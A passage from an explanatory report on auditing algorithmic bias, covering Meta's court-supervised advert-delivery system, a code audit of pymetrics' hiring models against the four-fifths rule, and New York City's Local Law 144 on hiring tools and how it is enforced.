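In all 18 pairs, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, the system brought it below 5%. The variance by sex needed less correction, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 adverts run without the system. The team could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the adverts run with the system. This makes those adverts look closer to the baseline than they may have been. Even so, the system clearly changed who saw the adverts.

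The system also reduced the number of people adverts reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six pairs, the hair-care advert, which Meta's software showed mostly to Black users and women without the system, reached fewer people in both of the groups compared. This is levelling down, where a gap closes because the better-served group loses and nobody gains.

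The extension to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement sets no targets, seems to have achieved little. When the hair-care advert was labelled as housing, about 43–44% of impressions went to Black users. When it was labelled as a job or credit advert, 55–60% did, close to the 60–65% without any label. The test used only one advert with three audiences, but it suggests that a voluntary version of a system may not work as well as one a court supervises.

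The researchers then tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among four separate campaigns aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Ordinary advertisers seldom have the group data to do this, but Meta could use its own estimates.

Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. The department's case page lists five reviewer's reports, the last of which Guidehouse updated in December 2024. Neither the department nor Meta appears to have announced what would happen after oversight ended. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study of advert delivery published in May, still describes the system as operating for housing, job and credit adverts. Without new reports, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta still meets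 the old targets.

### Hiring models built to pass the four-fifths rule

Guidehouse could check only Meta's totals, but Christo Wilson and colleagues inspected a company's source code for an audit they published in 2021. The company, pymetrics, sold a hiring test in which applicants played short computer games that measured traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's successful employees from other players. It then tested the model on past players who had reported their sex and race, and was supposed to release the model only if it satisfied the four-fifths rule.

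The auditors checked whether the code carried out this test correctly, whether information about sex or race could leak into training, and whether an employee could bypass the test by mistake or on purpose. They concluded that pymetrics did what it claimed. The company paid for the audit and some of its staff co-authored the paper, which is a reason for caution, although the paper disclosed both facts.

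An audit of this kind confirms that a company runs its own test properly. It does not establish that the model picks good employees. The auditors did not examine that question, but an employer would have to answer it if the model had a disparate impact. Passing the test also does not guarantee the same ratio among a client's applicants, who may be a different mix of people from the past players, so the client has to repeat the calculation on its own applicants.

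### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers to publish such calculations. Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that help employers choose candidates for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must test each tool every year, and the employer must post the results online and tell applicants about the tool.

If the tool accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios from each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for everyone in the data. The results must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

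A ratio based on the median score can miss a large disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 520 people in group A and 480 in group B score above the median. The published ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 130 of them are from A and 70 from B, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.54.

Pooling data can also hide a disparity between groups, because under some conditions an employer may publish an audit based on data from several clients of the same vendor. Suppose one employer's tool passes 50 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, a ratio of 0.6, while other employers' tools pass 450 of 900 in each group. The combined ratio is 0.96. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audits do not cover age or disability, and the law does not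 require evidence that the tool predicts job performance.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so no audit result counts as a failure. Supporters hoped that publicity would push employers towards fairer tools and let applicants avoid the worst ones. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the required documents as a job seeker would, about five months after enforcement began. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

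The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use the same software and only one need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer with no audit online may have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may have an audit it prefers not to publish. The study calls this "null compliance" because outsiders can confirm compliance but not noncompliance.

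Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, but the published audits probably overrepresent good results, so they don't show that hiring tools in New York are mostly fair. An employer with a poor result has good reasons to withhold it, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the fines. Those range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year by the study's calculation.

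### The state's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists, and *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints when it was published. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks.

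The department had examined 32 companies and identified one case of possible non-compliance. At the same companies, the state's auditors identified 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The Comptroller's newsletter, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), reports that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, which is when enforcement matters most. The 17 are only possible violations, because the auditors faced the same uncertainty as the students about which tools the law covers. But the difference is too large for that uncertainty alone to explain, and suggests that the department was not looking hard enough.

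The auditors made 13 recommendations, and the city agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI expects stronger and more structured enforcement. Better enforcement would produce more published audits, but it would not change how auditors calculate the ratios or give the city a minimum ratio to enforce. Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its human-rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.
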